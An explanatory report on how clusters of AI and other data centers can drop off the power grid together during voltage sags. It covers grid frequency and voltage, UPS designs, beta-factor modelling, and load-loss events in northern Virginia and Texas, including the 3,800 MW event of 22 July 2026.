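# Correlated failure of AI data centers as a systemic infrastructure risk

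## How power grids and data centers depend on each other

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Data centers store bank records and run websites, company software and most artificial intelligence. Engineers measure their size by the electricity they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A 1 GW site draws about as much as a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Data centers made up 4% of US electricity demand in 2024, and Idaho National Laboratory (2026), in *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth*, cites a forecast of 12% for 2028.

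Computers stop almost at once when they lose power, so most data centers keep batteries and generators on site. The grid, in turn, works only while supply equals demand, and a large site that switches to its own batteries instantly removes as much demand as a city uses. Engineers call it correlated failure when several sites do this together more often than they would if each acted independently. On 22 July 2026, a defect on one power line in northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 3,800 MW of demand, the largest event of its kind that PJM, the grid operator there, has experienced.

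### Supply, demand and frequency

A power grid stores almost no electricity, so generators have to produce power at the same rate customers use it. Any surplus speeds up the generators, and any shortfall slows them down.

Most power stations make electricity by turning a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on one connected grid turn in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids, compares the grid to a single large machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If generators put in more power than customers take out, the surplus speeds up the rotors and frequency rises. If they put in less, the rotors slow down and frequency falls. Operators try to keep supply and demand balanced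 so that frequency stays steady.

When a large block of demand suddenly disappears, grid frequency rises. Turbines still receive the same steam, gas or water, but the electrical load holding them back has shrunk, so they speed up. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, compares the abrupt loss of a load of several hundred megawatts to the loss of a large generator, with the opposite effect on frequency.

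The weight of the spinning rotors slows the change in frequency during the first seconds. Governors, which work like a car's cruise control, cut the fuel, steam or water going into the turbines when they run fast and add to it when they run slow. This stops the frequency from drifting further but doesn't reverse the change. Over the next one to ten minutes, the operator's control system adjusts the output of selected power stations until the grid is back at 60 Hz.

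These defenses were developed to handle the loss of generation. Generators break down somewhere every day, and according to NERC, governors provide most of their benefit when frequency has fallen. Planners have long prepared for the loss of big power stations, but NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) points out that they have not prepared in the same way for equally large losses of demand. If frequency rises far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators, and the surplus of power can turn into a shortage.

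How far frequency moves depends on the size of the grid. North America has four separate grids, called interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. Each has its own frequency, shared by everyone on it. A loss that barely changes the frequency of the Eastern Interconnection would change the frequency of the much smaller Texas grid a good deal more.

### Who runs the grid

PJM balances supply and demand across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. It was serving about 100,000 MW on the morning of the Virginia event. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, does the same job for the whole Texas Interconnection. Within PJM's territory, the utility Dominion Energy owns the lines and serves most customers in much of Virginia. PJM decides which power stations run, and Dominion maintains the lines to the data centers.

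Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards, they bind the companies that own and operate the US grid. FERC can also order NERC to write or change a standard. FERC's *Order Setting Deadline for Compliance* (2010) recounts that in 2007 the commission approved a batch of NERC's balancing rules and ordered changes to them in the same decision. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for computational loads, the regulators' term for data centers, AI computing sites and cryptocurrency mines.

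### Voltage

Voltage drives current through equipment, much as pressure drives water through a pipe. The power a device receives is roughly its voltage multiplied by its current. Long-distance lines in Virginia run at 230,000 or 500,000 volts, while a server rack runs at about 50 volts. To compare voltages at such different levels, engineers use per unit (pu), which is the voltage at a given point as a fraction of its normal value there, so 0.5 pu is half of normal. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place.

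Voltage also rises when demand disappears. Voltage drops as current flows down a long line, and utilities compensate with capacitor banks, which raise the local voltage. When demand at the far end disappears, most of that drop does too, but the capacitors keep raising the voltage. Operators respond by switching capacitor banks off, and they need to do so quickly because high voltage can itself cause sensitive equipment to disconnect. In Virginia in July 2026, some banks also disconnected automatically, according to the Dominion slides that accompany Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

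### Faults, sags and reclosing

A fault is a short circuit or similar defect on the grid. It can happen when lightning jumps across an insulator, a branch touches a wire, or a connector breaks. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* describes most faults on overhead lines as transient and usually caused by bad weather.

Relays at the ends of the line detect a fault and open circuit breakers, which disconnect the line from the rest of the grid. On the line that failed in July 2026, Dominion's breakers cleared every fault in two to three cycles of the 60 Hz grid, or about 33 to 50 milliseconds. NERC measured clearing times of 42 to 66 milliseconds for a series of faults on another 230,000-volt line in July 2024. In both cases the equipment worked as designed.

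For those few cycles, though, the short circuit draws a very large current from every direction, which reached 28,800 amperes in the 2026 case. This current causes a voltage drop in each line and transformer it passes through, so the voltage is close to zero at the fault and rises with electrical distance from it. The result is a voltage sag across a wide area that begins and ends at practically the same moment everywhere. In the part of Virginia that lost demand in 2024, voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu, which households might have noticed as a flicker in their lights.

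Most faults disappear once the line loses power, so utilities set breakers to close again automatically. This automatic reclosing usually returns the line to service in seconds. If the fault is permanent, the breaker closes onto the short circuit, voltage sags across the region again, and the breaker reopens. After a set number of attempts, it locks open until a crew repairs the line.

In the 2024 incident, each end of the line made three reclosing attempts. The first attempts at the two ends coincided and the rest were staggered, so one broken component produced six faults in 82 seconds. The utility had only one failed line, but equipment that counts voltage sags, as some data center controls do, would have counted six disturbances.

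### From the substation to the server

A large data center usually takes power directly from the high-voltage transmission network through its own substation, then reduces the voltage in stages. The simulated 100 MW site in *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) reduces it from 345,000 volts to 34,500 and then to 480. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries and its electronics. Finally, power supply units in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, convert it to low-voltage direct current.

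In that simulated site, computing makes up 80% of the load, and motors like those that drive fans and pumps make up the other 20%. Real sites vary a lot. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Loads*, another study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, that the industry's average ratio of total energy to computing energy is about 1.56. Google reports 1.09 for its own sites. For every 100 MW of computing, an average data center therefore needs about another 56 MW for cooling, lighting and losses, while a Google data center needs about 9 MW. Even in an efficient building, where cooling uses little power compared with computing, the servers have to shut down before they overheat if cooling stops and no spare system takes over. The motors also have their own controls and may react to a voltage sag differently from the UPS. In the simulation, they disconnect during a deep sag,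 then draw a burst of extra power when the voltage returns.

The most common UPS design, double conversion, turns incoming alternating current into direct current and then back into alternating current for the servers, with the battery connected to the direct-current link between the two stages. The servers receive clean power regardless of grid conditions, and the battery is already in circuit if the supply fails.

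Power is voltage times current, so when the grid voltage drops, a UPS has to draw more current to supply the servers with the same power. At 0.8 pu it has to draw 1.25 times its normal current, and at 0.5 pu it would need twice its normal current, which is more than its electronics can handle. Meier and colleagues describe how the input stage reaches its current limit and shuts down. The battery then carries the servers, and the site stops drawing that power from the grid. Many units are also set to switch to battery sooner.

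When a data center switches from the grid to backup power during a voltage sag, engineers call the switch a load transfer. The servers keep running, so there is no service loss. But as *Voltage Ride-Through in Large Loads* (2026) points out, the switch is a load loss for the grid, meaning that demand suddenly disappears. A site achieves ride-through if it stays connected during the sag or returns to the grid at once.

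The next step depends on how long the site stays on its batteries. Meier and colleagues list typical battery running times of one to two minutes at the largest cloud companies' sites, five minutes at smaller cloud and shared sites, and ten to fifteen minutes at sites serving financial firms, though elsewhere they give a lower range of seconds to tens of seconds. A site can return from battery power to the grid within seconds. If grid voltage stays bad, or the site's controls still treat the grid as unreliable, backup generators start. These are usually diesel engines and normally have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, so a voltage sag lasting a twentieth of a second can take a data center off the grid for half an hour.

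### Three designs of UPS

Owners of data centers involved in the 2024 Virginia event described three backup power designs to NERC. In a centralized system, one unit of roughly 2 to 5 MW protects a whole section of the building, with a battery bank beside it. The battery bank covers short disturbances and, in an outage, supplies the load until a generator is running.

A decentralized system does the same with many small units in the racks, each of about 3 to 4 kilowatts. Designs from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware specifications, put the battery next to the rack's own power supply, so power reaches the rack without passing through a large central UPS. When voltage recovers after a brief sag, both battery systems normally return the load to the grid immediately.

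The rotary system uses a flywheel instead of a battery. Grid power keeps the flywheel spinning, and when the supply falters, the flywheel drives a generator for the few seconds a diesel engine needs to start and take over through a clutch. The UPS and backup generator are in effect one machine, which suits a site preparing for a long outage. The design is less suitable for the grid because the engine starts even when a disturbance lasts only milliseconds, and staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

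### AI data centers and where they stand

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings close together that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. This is usually graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, or custom equivalents such as Google's TPUs. Power takes much the same path from substation to rack as in other data centers, but AI racks draw more of it. Meier and colleagues give 30 kilowatts or more per rack, compared with 10 to 15 for ordinary computing. Sites that train AI models also often leave out the UPS for their servers, because the training software saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last save. At those sites, a deep enough voltage sag stops the computing as well as the demand on the grid.

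The largest AI data center in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1,246 MW of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI. Weeks earlier, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at about 946 MW, second to a 1,037 MW Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. Epoch works largely from satellite images and permits, and estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures also exclude cooling and other overhead, which typically adds 20 to 50%, so the whole Memphis site could draw roughly 1,500 to 1,900 MW at full capacity. Microsoft is building a campus in Wisconsin that Epoch expects to reach 2,263 MW of computing hardware in 2028.

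The 99 AI sites that Epoch tracks have a total capacity of 20.4 GW including overhead, nearly twice New York City's peak demand, although average use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. Fifteen of the sites are in Texas, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. ERCOT had 5,728 MW of large loads in operation in February 2026 and another 17,181 MW at earlier stages of its connection process, according to conference slides from NERC (2026). These figures include industrial plants as well as data centers.

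Clustering matters because a single voltage sag can reach many nearby data centers at once. Utilities have always lost some demand during faults, but Shamseldein and colleagues point out that homes, shops and ordinary factories are "geographically dispersed and electrically diverse", so only a little drops off at a time. A 500 MW facility connects at one point on the network, so a sag there can remove far more demand at once than if the same load were spread over thousands of customers.

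Northern Virginia is the extreme case. Dominion uses the term "pocket" for a dense group of data centers, and its slides put the highest load at 4,248 MW in the Loudoun County pocket and 2,186 MW in the Prince William County pocket. The two peaks came at different times, so their sum overstates the combined peak. Total data center load equals 27% of the utility's previous record peak. These figures don't separate AI from other computing, and much of the load may be ordinary cloud services. The two counties share a border, and on 22 July 2026 voltage sags from one faulted line moved load off the grid in both.

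## What counts as a correlated failure

The Virginia data centers failed together in the everyday sense, but reliability engineers use a stricter test. Two units are independent if knowing that one has failed does not change the odds that the other has. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls two units positively dependent if the failure of either makes the other's failure more likely. The chance that both fail is then higher than the product of their separate chances. Correlated failure means positive dependence in a group of any size, so two sites that happen to lose power on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons do not count.

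Saying that components fail "together" requires a time limit. Rausand gives the example of rising humidity in a room of gas detectors. The damp air makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart, so staff can often replace one detector before the next one fails. Engineers usually base the limit on the length of the task, such as the hours a plane spends in the air. For a grid, a sensible limit is the time the operator needs to recover from the first loss, which was nine minutes for PJM in July 2026. For people who depend on the computing, the limit is the length of the outage.

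### Load loss and service loss

A unit fails when it can't do what someone requires of it. A data center's customers need it to keep computing, while the grid operator needs it to keep drawing power through a brief disturbance. If it transfers its load to backup power during the disturbance, it meets the customers' need but not the operator's.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services but writes in a personal capacity, describes the owner's side in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). To the owner, the transfer to battery power is "a clean success", with no sign of a problem in the event log. Owners set their controls to disconnect from the grid early because "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". That is true for the owner, but the transfer burdens the grid operator and the power stations.

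NERC used the term "customer-initiated load reduction" in a 2025 alert, and a draft NERC white paper on ride-through now introduces it as a formal term, according to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026). Mark Henry is chief engineer at Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. The term attributes the switching to customers, which fits the 2024 Virginia event, in which utility equipment disconnected none of the lost load. It leaves open whether anything failed, which depends on whose requirement is applied.

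When a data center transfers its load to backup power, the grid loses that load but the data center's services keep running. A software crash can interrupt service while the servers still draw power. At sites with no UPS for their servers, a deep voltage sag causes both load loss and service loss. Evidence of one is therefore weak evidence of the other.

### Common causes and cascades

Zio (2025), in lecture slides from the Politecnico di Milano, divides dependent failures into two groups. In a common-cause failure, several units fail as a direct result of a shared cause. His example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned cables serving several safety systems. In a cascading failure, one unit's failure causes the next. The standard example is the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. When a power line drops out, the remaining lines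 have to carry its load, which makes them more likely to drop out too.

The July 2026 event included both a common-cause failure and a cascade. According to PJM, sites drawing 2,970 MW first disconnected in response to the fault itself. Their disconnection raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two waves need different remedies. Owners could prevent the first by changing how their sites respond to a voltage sag. The second would also have been smaller if the voltage had risen less, regardless of the sag settings.

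The word "cascading" has a narrower meaning in US grid regulation. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure terms, reproduces NERC's definition: an uncontrolled, successive loss of grid equipment that interrupts supply over a wide area and that nobody can keep within limits set by earlier studies. The second wave in Virginia doesn't meet that definition, because PJM contained it. The glossary also gives a definition from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001): a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a failure in another, such as a power cut that stops a water pump. Writing on data centers uses all three meanings, sometimes within a page of each other.

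Rausand separates the root cause of a common-cause failure, which explains why a unit failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. In Virginia the root cause was a voltage sag, and the coupling factors were location and similar equipment with similar settings. Rausand suggests looking for coupling factors in what units have in common, such as design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures or place. Data centers have many such similarities. In Savalia's account, no individual setting was wrong, but the industry copied reference designs from campus to campus until "correlated design produced correlated tripping".

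### The beta-factor model

A small shared cause of failure barely changes the averages but greatly increases the risk of many sites failing together. Suppose a region has 60 data centers of 50 MW each, or 3,000 MW in all, and each site has a 5% chance of disconnecting from the grid during any one fault. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Virginia.

If the sites act independently, each fault disconnects an average of three, or 150 MW. About 97% of faults remove 300 MW or less. To lose 1,000 MW, the region would need at least 20 sites to disconnect at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 175 billion per fault. With 50 faults a year, that would happen about once in 3.5 billion years.

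The beta-factor model adds a shared cause. Rausand describes it as the most commonly used model of common-cause failure, largely because it needs only one extra number. Each unit's failure rate λ has an independent part and a part λc that comes from causes striking every unit at the same time. Beta is the shared fraction:

β = λc / λ

It is also the chance, once one unit has failed, that the failure is a shared one and all the others have gone too.

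If β is 10% for the 60 sites, the shared cause accounts for half a percentage point of each site's 5% chance of leaving, so one fault in 200 removes all 60 sites. In the other 199 faults, each site leaves independently with a chance of about 4.5%, which keeps its overall chance at 5%. Those 199 faults remove about 136 MW each on average and the shared-cause fault removes 3,000 MW, so the average over all 200 is still 150 MW.

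| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Average loss per fault | Chance of losing 1,000 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 150 MW | 1 in 175 billion |
| 1% | 150 MW | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 150 MW | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 150 MW | 1 in 20 |

At 50 faults a year, the grid loses all 3,000 MW about once every four years if β is 10%, and about once every 40 years if β is 1%. Even the lower rate matters because grid equipment lasts for decades. The largest jump in the table is from no shared cause to a slight one.

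An operator who relied on experience could easily miss this. With β at 10%, there is a 61% chance that 100 faults in a row will pass with nothing unusual, and each would look much like a fault in the independent case. Rausand notes that β is also hard to estimate, because common-cause events are so rare that statistically significant results are difficult to get. Engineers therefore often use checklists. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation and diversity of design, and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a safety action. That range is only a loose guide to data centers, which are far more complicated than a pressure sensor, but nearby campuses built to one reference design would probably do badly on separation and diversity.

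One well-known weakness of the model is that a shared event must disconnect every site, while real disturbances have disconnected some sites and left their neighbors connected. This matters less than it might seem. Suppose the shared cause instead gives each site a 50% chance of disconnecting and occurs twice as often, in 1 of every 100 faults. The average loss is still 150 MW, the typical large loss falls to 1,500 MW, and the chance of losing at least 1,000 MW doubles to about 1 in 100.

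Rausand also criticizes how the model treats remedies. It holds the total failure rate fixed, so lowering β automatically raises the rate of independent failures, which makes no sense if the remedy removed a cause of failure. In the example, sites that removed their shared cause would leave in about 4.5% of faults rather than 5%, and the average loss would fall by about 14 MW, to 136 MW. That reduction is trivial compared with the benefit of never losing all 60 sites at once, so a utility that judged the remedy by the average loss would badly undervalue it.

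The 5% chance is also per fault. Over all the hours of a year, even the "independent" sites would look correlated, because they disconnect only when a fault happens. The example measures the additional correlation from sites reacting alike to the same fault, and the owners can change that part.

### Concentration and systemic risk

Concentration means that many users depend on one site, region or provider, whether or not it ever fails. Bateman et al. write that many sectors of the economy now rely on the same critical technology products and services, which gathers risk into "an unknown number of possible failure points". Concentration increases the damage from a single failure, while correlation makes simultaneous failures more likely. The two have the same effect at the extreme, where a single 3,000 MW campus with one set of controls and a 5% chance of disconnecting per fault would match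 the bottom row of the table.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure's consequences spread far enough to stop a service society relies on. Cybersecurity, a neighboring field, has no single, widely accepted definition of systemic risk, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Welburn and Strong (2021), in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, treat systemic cyber risk as risk that spreads across interdependent systems and can start from cascading, common-cause or even independent failures. One isolated breakdown can be systemic if enough people depend on what broke.

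Scheuermann, in *Cyber Risks, Systemic Risks, and Cyber Insurance*, sets a more demanding test for digital networks. The parts of the network must be standardized and interdependent, harm must be able to cascade through them, and it must spread too fast for anyone to contain. The Virginia data centers come close to meeting the standardization condition, and the second wave was a kind of cascade. But operators contained the event, so on Scheuermann's test July 2026 was a warning at most. It was also a warning at most under the broader definition, because the public's electricity stayed on even though the region lost about 3,800 MW of demand in a correlated failure.

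### Hard cases

During a heat wave in early July 2026, an emergency order allowed utilities in PJM's territory to cut off data centers that had backup generation, as a last resort to avoid outages for homes and other customers. On 2 July PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, S&P Global reported. PJM never had to go further, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), which oversees grid reliability in much of the region. If it had, dozens of sites might have disconnected together. That would not have been a correlated failure, because PJM would have required the disconnection, chosen its time and known roughly how much demand would go. But if generators at some of those sites had then failed to start, perhaps because of the same heat, the sites' computing would have stopped together, and that would have been a common-cause service loss.

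When the cooling in one data center fails and thousands of customers lose their websites, whether the failure is correlated depends on whether one counts services or data centers. It looks like a common-cause failure if one counts services, since thousands of them stopped for one reason. But only one data center has failed, and the damage is large because so many customers relied on it. Counting data centers is more useful here because it separates two problems that need different solutions. Spreading customers over more buildings helps when the cooling breaks down in one of them, but not when a heat wave disables the cooling in all of them.

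When a faulty software update takes down every region of a cloud provider, the outage is a correlated failure, even though it may barely affect the grid. The World Economic Forum (2022) classifies such cases as common-cause risk, which arises when many organizations use the same hardware, software or communication tools. Distance between sites protects them from a shared voltage sag but not from a fault in shared software. The failure is still common-cause if the update reaches the regions one by one over an hour, as long as the update causes each region to fail. If customers' traffic moves from the failed regions to a healthy one and overloads it, that region's failure is a cascade.

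Many AI models might also give the same wrong answer, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. This similarity is a coupling factor, and the harm could be serious. But every server would still be running and every user would get a reply, so the error would cause no load loss or service loss and would not count as a data center failure.

### The systemic-risk argument

The case for calling correlated data center failure a systemic risk combines claims about engineering, regulation and dependence on AI. It is easier to judge as six premises:

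1. Many data centers react alike to one disturbance.
2. Their combined reaction can exceed what a grid can absorb.
3. Present remedies will not remove this danger in time.
4. This or another shared cause can stop the computing itself.
5. Critical services rely on the same computing without a ready substitute.
6. Failures can pass between power, computing and services.

A grid emergency requires only premises 1 to 3. Similar reactions and a large enough combined loss make one possible, and slow remedies keep it possible as more data centers connect. This can happen without any server stopping. The three premises don't depend on how important AI is, because a grid operator has the same problem whatever the lost megawatts were used for. Premise 2 is the easiest to check by calculation, because it compares the size of a loss with a limit that engineers can estimate. Premise 3 depends on how quickly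 regulators and owners act, and PJM doesn't expect the first enforceable ride-through rules until 2027.

The wider claim is that data center failures could stop services across society. In a purely digital version, a bad update stops the computing, and hospitals or payment systems have nothing to switch to. This version doesn't involve the power grid and needs only premises 4 and 5. In the full version, a disturbance spreads from the grid into computing and then into essential services, or in the opposite direction, which requires all six premises. Someone who was 80% sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only about 26% sure that all six are true.

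In July 2026, thousands of megawatts of data centers reacted the same way within moments by switching to backup power, which strongly supports premise 1. The backup power worked, so the same event is also mild evidence against premise 4, at least for voltage sags that last a fraction of a second.

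## Recorded events in Virginia and Texas

According to NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026), NERC has analyzed "numerous load loss events", in which large blocks of demand disappear from the grid, on the Eastern and Texas grids since 2022. Few of these events have a public account that gives the size, cause and aftermath. The best-documented ones happened in northern Virginia, where data centers disconnected from the grid, and in Texas, where the lost load was mostly cryptocurrency mines.

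### 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia, which Reuters (2025) identified as Dominion's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax. An arrestor is a surge protector that carries lightning current to the ground, and a broken one can leave the line permanently shorted. During the six voltage sags that followed, about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid.

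The loss came from a wide area. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a slide deck by a NERC engineer, lists about 60 connection points across 25 to 30 substations. Each connection point lost between 2 and 85 MW, and the largest loss was under 6% of the total. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) gives about 70 data centers, perhaps because it counted buildings and Bauer counted connections.

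Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Voltage in the area reached 1.07 pu. Katelynn Vance, a transmission planning manager at Dominion, said at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) that operators saw a rise of about 10,000 volts on the 230,000-volt network. Operators switched off nine capacitor banks within seven minutes to lower the voltage. Two nearby automatic devices helped by absorbing reactive power, the part of an electrical flow that raises or lowers voltage without delivering energy.

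About 1,260 MW of the 1,500 MW disconnected at the same moment, during the third sag, and stayed off the grid for hours after the voltage recovered. According to Bauer's slides, this puzzled NERC's investigators because batteries normally return the load to the grid at once. In a call with the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, they learned that many sites had disturbance counters, which keep a site on backup power until staff switch it back by hand. This explanation had to come from the owners because the utility's measurements could show only that the load was gone.

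### February 2025 and the smaller transfers

The next large event came on 17 February 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, the same as in July 2024. Thomas, Quint and Baker (2025) put it at 1,800 MW in *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*. Thomas and Quint run Elevate, an engineering consultancy, and Baker works for the energy group GridLab.

Vance told the NERC conference in February 2026 that Dominion had seen several load transfers since July 2024, ranging from 500 to 1,700 MW. If that range is right, no event reached 1,800 MW, and at least one exceeded 1,500 MW. The simplest reading is that the February 2025 event was the 1,700 MW one and that PJM rounded when it described both early events as "about 1,500 MW each". This is a guess, because none of the three sources explains how it measured the loss, and the choice of method can easily shift a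 total by a few hundred megawatts, as the July 2026 figures show.

The Wall Street Journal reports that about 40 data centers were involved in February 2025, compared with about 70 in July 2024. Even on PJM's lower figure, the average site dropped about 37 MW in February, up from about 21 MW the summer before. PJM gives no peak frequency or voltage for February. Dominion adds only that every transfer in this period, including February's, followed a fault that ended with a line locked out in the northern Virginia area, and that its protective equipment worked as designed each time.

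Vance did not give dates or individual sizes for the remaining transfers, but she reported that each event affected between 18 and 40 substations. The load took more than three hours to return after the first two events, presumably those of July 2024 and February 2025, while most of it returned in roughly 1 to 15 minutes after the later ones. The quicker return might mean that owners had changed their settings, or just that the later faults triggered fewer disturbance counters.

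Dominion also found that some data centers rode through these faults without any transfer, regardless of their distance from the damaged line. Sites belonging to the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar sags. A site's equipment and settings therefore seem to matter more than its distance from the fault. This qualifies premise 1, that the sites react alike, because an unknown share of them don't, although a large share do.

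The share is unknown partly because few sites have good enough meters. Dominion has high-resolution meters at the connection points of 51 data centers. Its other instruments are at transmission substations, where they record the combined behavior of everything downstream. Many sites can draw power from more than one feeder, so engineers sometimes had trouble working out which substation was supplying a data center during the fault.

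A second gap, harder to fill, is that Dominion's list includes only the faults that led to a transfer. Without a count of the faults that did not, nobody can use the record to estimate the chance that the next fault will remove 1,000 MW. That probability is the most important quantity in a model of correlated failure.

### 22 July 2026

The largest event began at 7:56 a.m. on a Wednesday on Dominion's 230,000-volt line 2031, where each phase runs on two parallel conductors. Right outside Round Table substation, one conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it at the end of a span and caused a short circuit between two phases. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's slides for PJM, the connection apparently overheated because its bolts had not been tightened to the correct torque. Crews checked the other bolts on the line, found no problems, and X-rayed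 the sleeves on the other phases.

Data centers in both Loudoun and Prince William counties dropped off the grid during the reclosing attempts, in waves of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW. The Dominion zone, the part of PJM's territory that the utility serves, lost about 22% of its demand within about a minute. If all the lost load came from the two county pockets, whose separate peaks add up to 6,434 MW, at least 60% of the data center load there disconnected. The real share was probably higher, since the two pockets were unlikely to both be at their peaks that morning.

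PJM measures its imbalance by area control error, which is positive when a region produces more power than it needs for its own customers and scheduled exports, with an adjustment for grid frequency. Area control error went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW in one minute. Much of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids, and PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, an increase about twice that of July 2024.

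Operators ordered power stations to cut their output. Some capacitor banks tripped automatically, which helped lower the voltage. Dominion also switched off other banks and connected two reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The second reactor was in service less than four minutes after the fault. Generators also absorbed reactive power, including 266 megavolt-amperes at one plant close to the event and 150 at one further away. PJM brought its control error back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. The data centers' owners moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

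Air Freight News' *Massive disconnect of power roils largest US electric grid* reported a voltage disturbance that people could feel from Washington to Chicago. Ting, which makes electrical sensors, found that the disturbance crossed the Eastern Interconnection within seconds, though the largest voltage swings were in Virginia and Maryland.

The fault was ordinary, and no relay malfunctioned. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, said of the data centers that "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

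Dominion noted, without explaining why, that a data center fed current back into the fault three times. It left that question and the cause of the failed joint to a formal root-cause analysis, which it said it would complete in September 2026. The analysis does not appear to be public as of early December, so the account above is still preliminary, as Dominion labels it.

Another Dominion transmission line tripped on 17 September 2026. According to ARLnow's *Dominion investigating tripped transmission line after flashes, booms and flickering lights* (2026), residents across northern Virginia saw two flashes and heard loud booms just before 9:30 p.m., and many noticed their lights flicker. Any fault on a major line can produce these effects, so they are not evidence that data centers disconnected from the grid. Without a figure for lost demand, the trip doesn't belong on the list of load-loss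 events.

### Why the July 2026 totals differ

Published totals for 22 July run from "roughly 3,000 MW" to 4,069 MW. Most of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

| What was measured | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand across all of PJM | 99,984 MW | 96,205 MW | 3,779 MW |
| Demand in the Dominion zone | 17,448 MW | 13,579 MW | 3,869 MW |
| Dominion's two waves, added together | – | – | 4,069 MW |

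The PJM figure is a net change across the operator's whole territory. Demand from other customers was rising at the same time, as it does on any summer weekday morning, which would hide a little of the loss. The Dominion figure is also a net change, but it covers a smaller area, so it hides less. The sum of the two waves is closer to a gross total. If some sites from the first wave had already returned when the second wave left, the sum would still include their loss, but the net figures would not. PJM's own "approximately 3,800 MW" is between the two net figures and is a fair summary.

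The lowest figures seem to be early estimates. Henry and Ting both give about 3 GW, which is close to the size of the first wave alone.

The times also disagree, and that is harder to explain. PJM's demand reached its low point at 7:56:45, down 3,779 MW. Dominion's timeline shows only the first 2,970 MW lost by then and puts the second wave 55 seconds later. It also lists three capacitor banks at 7:56:10, apparently when they switched off, 23 seconds before its first entry for lost load. Capacitor banks trip when voltage is high, and the loss of load raised the voltage, so Dominion's load readings probably lag behind the actual losses. If so, the two waves may have been much closer together than the timeline shows, and it is less certain that high voltage, rather than the original sags, caused the last 1,099 MW to disconnect.

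### Texas

The Texas record is better in one respect, because ERCOT's engineers have readings for individual sites. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, by ERCOT operations engineer Gravois (2025), lists the events in tables.

One analysis found 13 cases from 2020 to 2023 in which a grid fault led one or more large customers to cut their demand sharply. Eight involved only a single large industrial site on the Texas coast, so they were not correlated failures. In two others, large electronic loads and wind, solar or battery plants dropped out together. The remaining three involved several severe faults or a fault that lasted far too long, and many kinds of customers lost load.

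The worst of these occurred at 3:50 a.m. on 7 December 2022 in Far West Texas, when several faults occurred around a 138,000-volt station and a circuit breaker failed. The fault lasted 19 cycles, about a third of a second, whereas breakers in Gravois's other cases usually cleared faults in three or four cycles. Demand fell by about 1,560 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover, and 112 MW of conventional generation tripped.

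Most of the lost load was ordinary load. About 370 customers cut their demand, more than half of them by less than 2 MW each. Oil and gas facilities were the largest group, losing about 420 MW across 24 sites. Ten large electronic loads, which ERCOT believes were all cryptocurrency mines, lost a combined 162 MW, about a tenth of the total load lost.

The Texas event and the July 2024 event in Virginia involved nearly equal losses of demand, but frequency rose five times as far in Texas because its grid is much smaller. Ordinary customers in Far West Texas dropped 1,560 MW only after a third of a second of very low voltage. Virginia's data centers dropped about as much during far shorter voltage sags that the protection system had handled correctly. Large losses of demand are not new, but with data centers a routine fault can cause one.

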